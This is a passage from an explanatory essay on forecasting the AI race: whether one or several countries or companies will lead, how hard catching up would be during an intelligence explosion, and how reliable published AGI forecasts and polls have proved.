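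The three questions aren't independent, so you can't simply multiply their probabilities. In the growth models, the acceleration that could produce superintelligence also widens leads. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance and hard catch-up has a 40 percent chance overall. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 20 percent. But if hard catch-up had a 60 percent chance with superintelligence and a 20 percent chance without it, the chance of both would be 30 percent.

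Events in 2026 don't clearly match any one scenario. Chinese companies are competing at the frontier, but Beijing hasn't mobilized the whole country for the effort. These companies have caught up within months while everyone's progress was fairly steady, so we can't infer how hard catching up would be during an intelligence explosion.

### Forecasts of who will be ahead

Most published forecasts of advanced AI give a date. A two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's essay series, lists several such forecasts. In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, gave it about 28 percent by 2030. These forecasts define AGI differently, and none of them predicts how many winners there will be. For example, three companies could reach AGI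 within weeks of each other in 2028, or one could reach it alone in 2040.

One poll does mention polarity. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether multipolar worlds will "compete away" more than 90 percent of the value that would otherwise survive. The question is about how bad such a world would be, not how likely it is. Commenters disagreed with each other. One replied that clever AIs could negotiate on behalf of the competing sides, while another cited models of technology races in which competitors neglect safety even though they would suffer much of the harm themselves. The forum's readers are far more interested in AI risk than most people, so even a clear majority wouldn't represent experts in general.

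Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that open models would fade bears more directly on whether a leader can exclude others. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* judged it wrong because the best open models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. The commenter counted Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AGI by 2027 and of a US government project to build it as still open. His larger claim, that a lead of months could be decisive, remains untested because no intelligence explosion has happened.

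Forecasts are often wrong even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The score depends on how bold the predictions were, but it gives reason to be wary of anyone who is sure about 2030.

Forecasters also make different mistakes about AI's abilities than about its revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which people predicted AI progress in 2025. Respondents expected the best model to score 88 percent on a well-known programming test, and it scored 81 percent. But they underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half, according to the AI Futures Project. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict which country will have the best model and still be wrong about who will earn the most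 from AI.

A better forecasting question would set a date and a measure. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that, on 31 December 2030, developers in at least two countries will have models as good as the best model from a year earlier.
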